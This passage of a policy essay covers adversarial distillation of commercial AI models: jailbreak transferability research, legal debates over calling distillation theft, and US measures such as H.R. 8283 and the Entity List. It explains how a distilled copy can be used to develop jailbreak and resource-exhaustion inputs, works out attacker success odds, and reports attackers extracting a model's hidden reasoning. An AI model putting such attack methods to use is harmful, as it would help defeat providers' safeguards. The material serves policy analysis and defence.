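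A later experiment supports that explanation. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), Angell, Brinkmann and He tested 33 attacks on 20 open models and found that attacks transferred better between models that represent harmless text in similar ways. When they trained one model on another's harmless answers, the two became more similar and more attacks transferred. Someone who copies a model by asking only harmless questions may therefore still get a copy that is useful for developing attacks on the original.

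In the 2026 tests, resource-exhaustion inputs developed on open models also lengthened commercial models' answers, though Chatter Attack's inputs lost much of their effect. The open models were not close copies of the commercial ones, so inputs developed on a close copy might work better.

An attack can succeed even if inputs that work on the copy rarely work on the original. If each input has an independent 10% chance of working on the original, an attacker who sends 20 has an 88% chance of at least one success. At 2% each, the chance is 33%. The attacker's main obstacle is that the copy does not include the provider's separate safety filters, which may block an input that would have worked on the original model.

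### Is distillation theft?

American officials often call adversarial distillation theft. Sokhansanj, whose commentary the Institute for Law and AI republished, argues that the term is inaccurate because the copier doesn't take the weights or the source code, and the provider still has its model afterwards. Toner similarly told the Senate that a developer cannot steal an entire model through distillation, but can use it to speed up or skip some stages of training.

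Sokhansanj considers what intellectual property the copier might have stolen. Copyright protects a model's code, but distillation doesn't copy the code. Copyright also doesn't protect the model's answers when they lack enough human authorship, because American law does not treat an AI system as an author. Patents offer little protection either, since training on answers doesn't by itself use a patented method.

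A trade secret is valuable information that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. A model's ordinary answers hardly qualify, because anyone with an account can get them. A provider's best argument is that the attacker used thousands of coordinated accounts to learn more than any ordinary customer could. A US appeals court allowed a claim of this kind in *Compulife Software v. Newman*, where a competitor had collected insurance quotes in bulk from a public website. Sokhansanj considers that case different because it also involved a private database and copied code. Toner thinks distillation might count as taking trade secrets if it lets a developer recreate a competitor's training data.

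In July, Sokhansanj wrote that the trade-secret argument would be different if copiers had obtained full private reasoning, but that there was no evidence they had. That changed in September, when OpenAI reported that operators had got a model to reproduce its hidden reasoning. Because OpenAI tries to keep that reasoning secret, a trade-secret claim over it would be stronger than one over ordinary answers. No court appears to have tested such a claim.

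Distillation often breaches the provider's terms of service. The provider could sue for breach of contract, but not every breach of contract is theft; sharing a streaming password, for example, is not.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes unauthorised access to computers. In 2021, the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* that people who may use a system don't break one part of the act merely by using the system for a forbidden purpose. A customer who openly asks questions and trains a model on the answers would probably be safe. Someone who returns under a false name after the provider has banned them might not be. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld convictions of people who entered others' personal details to get records from a public website. The act is the law that best fits the campaigns of 2026, because the alleged copiers used tens of thousands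 of fraudulent accounts. Just Security warns that prosecutors would still struggle to enforce charges against people in China.

AI providers can also be accused of hypocrisy, since they trained their own models on other people's work, largely without permission. Johnson (2026) notes in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* that several lawsuits over this are under way. Elon Musk also testified that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that AI companies generally distill each other's models.

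Just Security replies that writers and artists can sue American companies in American courts, and that the copiers used fraud to get around access controls. It adds that, whatever the companies did, the government has its own interest in keeping these abilities from China's military. These arguments justify action against fraudulent accounts, but not giving providers ownership of their models' answers when those models learned from text that other people wrote.

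### What the US government has done

On 23 April 2026, the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum on distillation. It described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", mostly based in China, and outlined planned steps to help American companies defend themselves and to hold the copiers accountable.

A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) records the vote as 43 to 0. The bill, as its sponsors introduced it, defines a model extraction attack as extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation to build or improve another model, in any of three ways:

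- getting round access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
- using fraudulent or unauthorised credentials
- breaking terms of service that forbid this use

Under H.R. 8283, the State Department would have 180 days to identify foreign attackers and the networks that sell them accounts, and would publish a list of the attackers. A government committee would then vote on adding the attackers to the Entity List, which restricts American companies' exports to listed firms. The president could also freeze the attackers' American assets. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates the bill's cost at $35 million through 2031.

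The bill had apparently not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) was still calling for its passage in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. In October, two House members proposed a milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, which would have NIST write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks. Johnson (2026) notes in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on.

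The government has been slower to punish companies. In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that a panel of agencies had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, but the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the government had listed no Chinese developer over distillation. None appears to have been added for that reason since. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for Chinese companies' large-scale use of advanced American chips in other countries, but it restricts computing power rather than copying.

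Just Security proposes sanctions in three phases. The government would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. It would then stop American cloud companies from renting them computing power for training, and sanction the people and account resellers behind the campaigns. If the copying continued, it would freeze the companies' assets. Each phase would include conditions for lifting the penalties, because the aim is to change the companies' behaviour.

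### The case against tougher measures

Adding a company to the Entity List may not stop it. The government listed Z.AI in January 2025, and by September 2026 the company had released the open model that worried the House committees. The listing may have slowed Z.AI down, but if the joint advisory is right, it did not prevent the company's copying. Just Security acknowledges that other listed Chinese companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks to continue restricted work.

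China could also retaliate. According to Just Security, the most serious risk is that China limits exports of critical minerals, because the United States has little capacity to process some of them itself. In September, China threatened countermeasures if Washington tried to constrain its AI models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

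The definition in the House bill covers much more than the campaigns of 2026. As introduced, the bill applies to any foreigner who carries out an extraction attack, wherever they live, and extraction counts as an attack if it breaks the terms of service. A Canadian student who used a genuine account to train a small open model on a chatbot's answers could therefore be put on the public list of attackers, while an American company that did the same thing on a much larger scale could not. The committee amended the bill before approving it, so a final version might be narrower.

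Providers could also change what counts as an attack by rewriting their terms. In November, OpenAI changed its terms to explicitly ban using its models to grade training material for competitors. 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reports that critics of a US bill against AI model theft want it to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also want a public summary of the evidence for each accusation, and explicit protection for open-source development and safety research. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that the bill already separates lawful distillation from theft. The bill does exclude training that follows the provider's terms, but that lets the provider decide which research is lawful.

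Toner told the Senate that academics commonly distil commercial models in their research, and that most people regard this as legitimate if the result doesn't compete with the original. Sokhansanj worries about competition, because a few large companies could keep learning from everyone else's work while stopping others from learning from theirs.

Both prefer targeting fraudulent access and helping companies share information about it. AI companies already exchange some warnings about distillation, but Toner said their lawyers advise them to limit this for fear of breaking antitrust law. Guidance from the Justice Department could reduce that fear without a new definition of theft.
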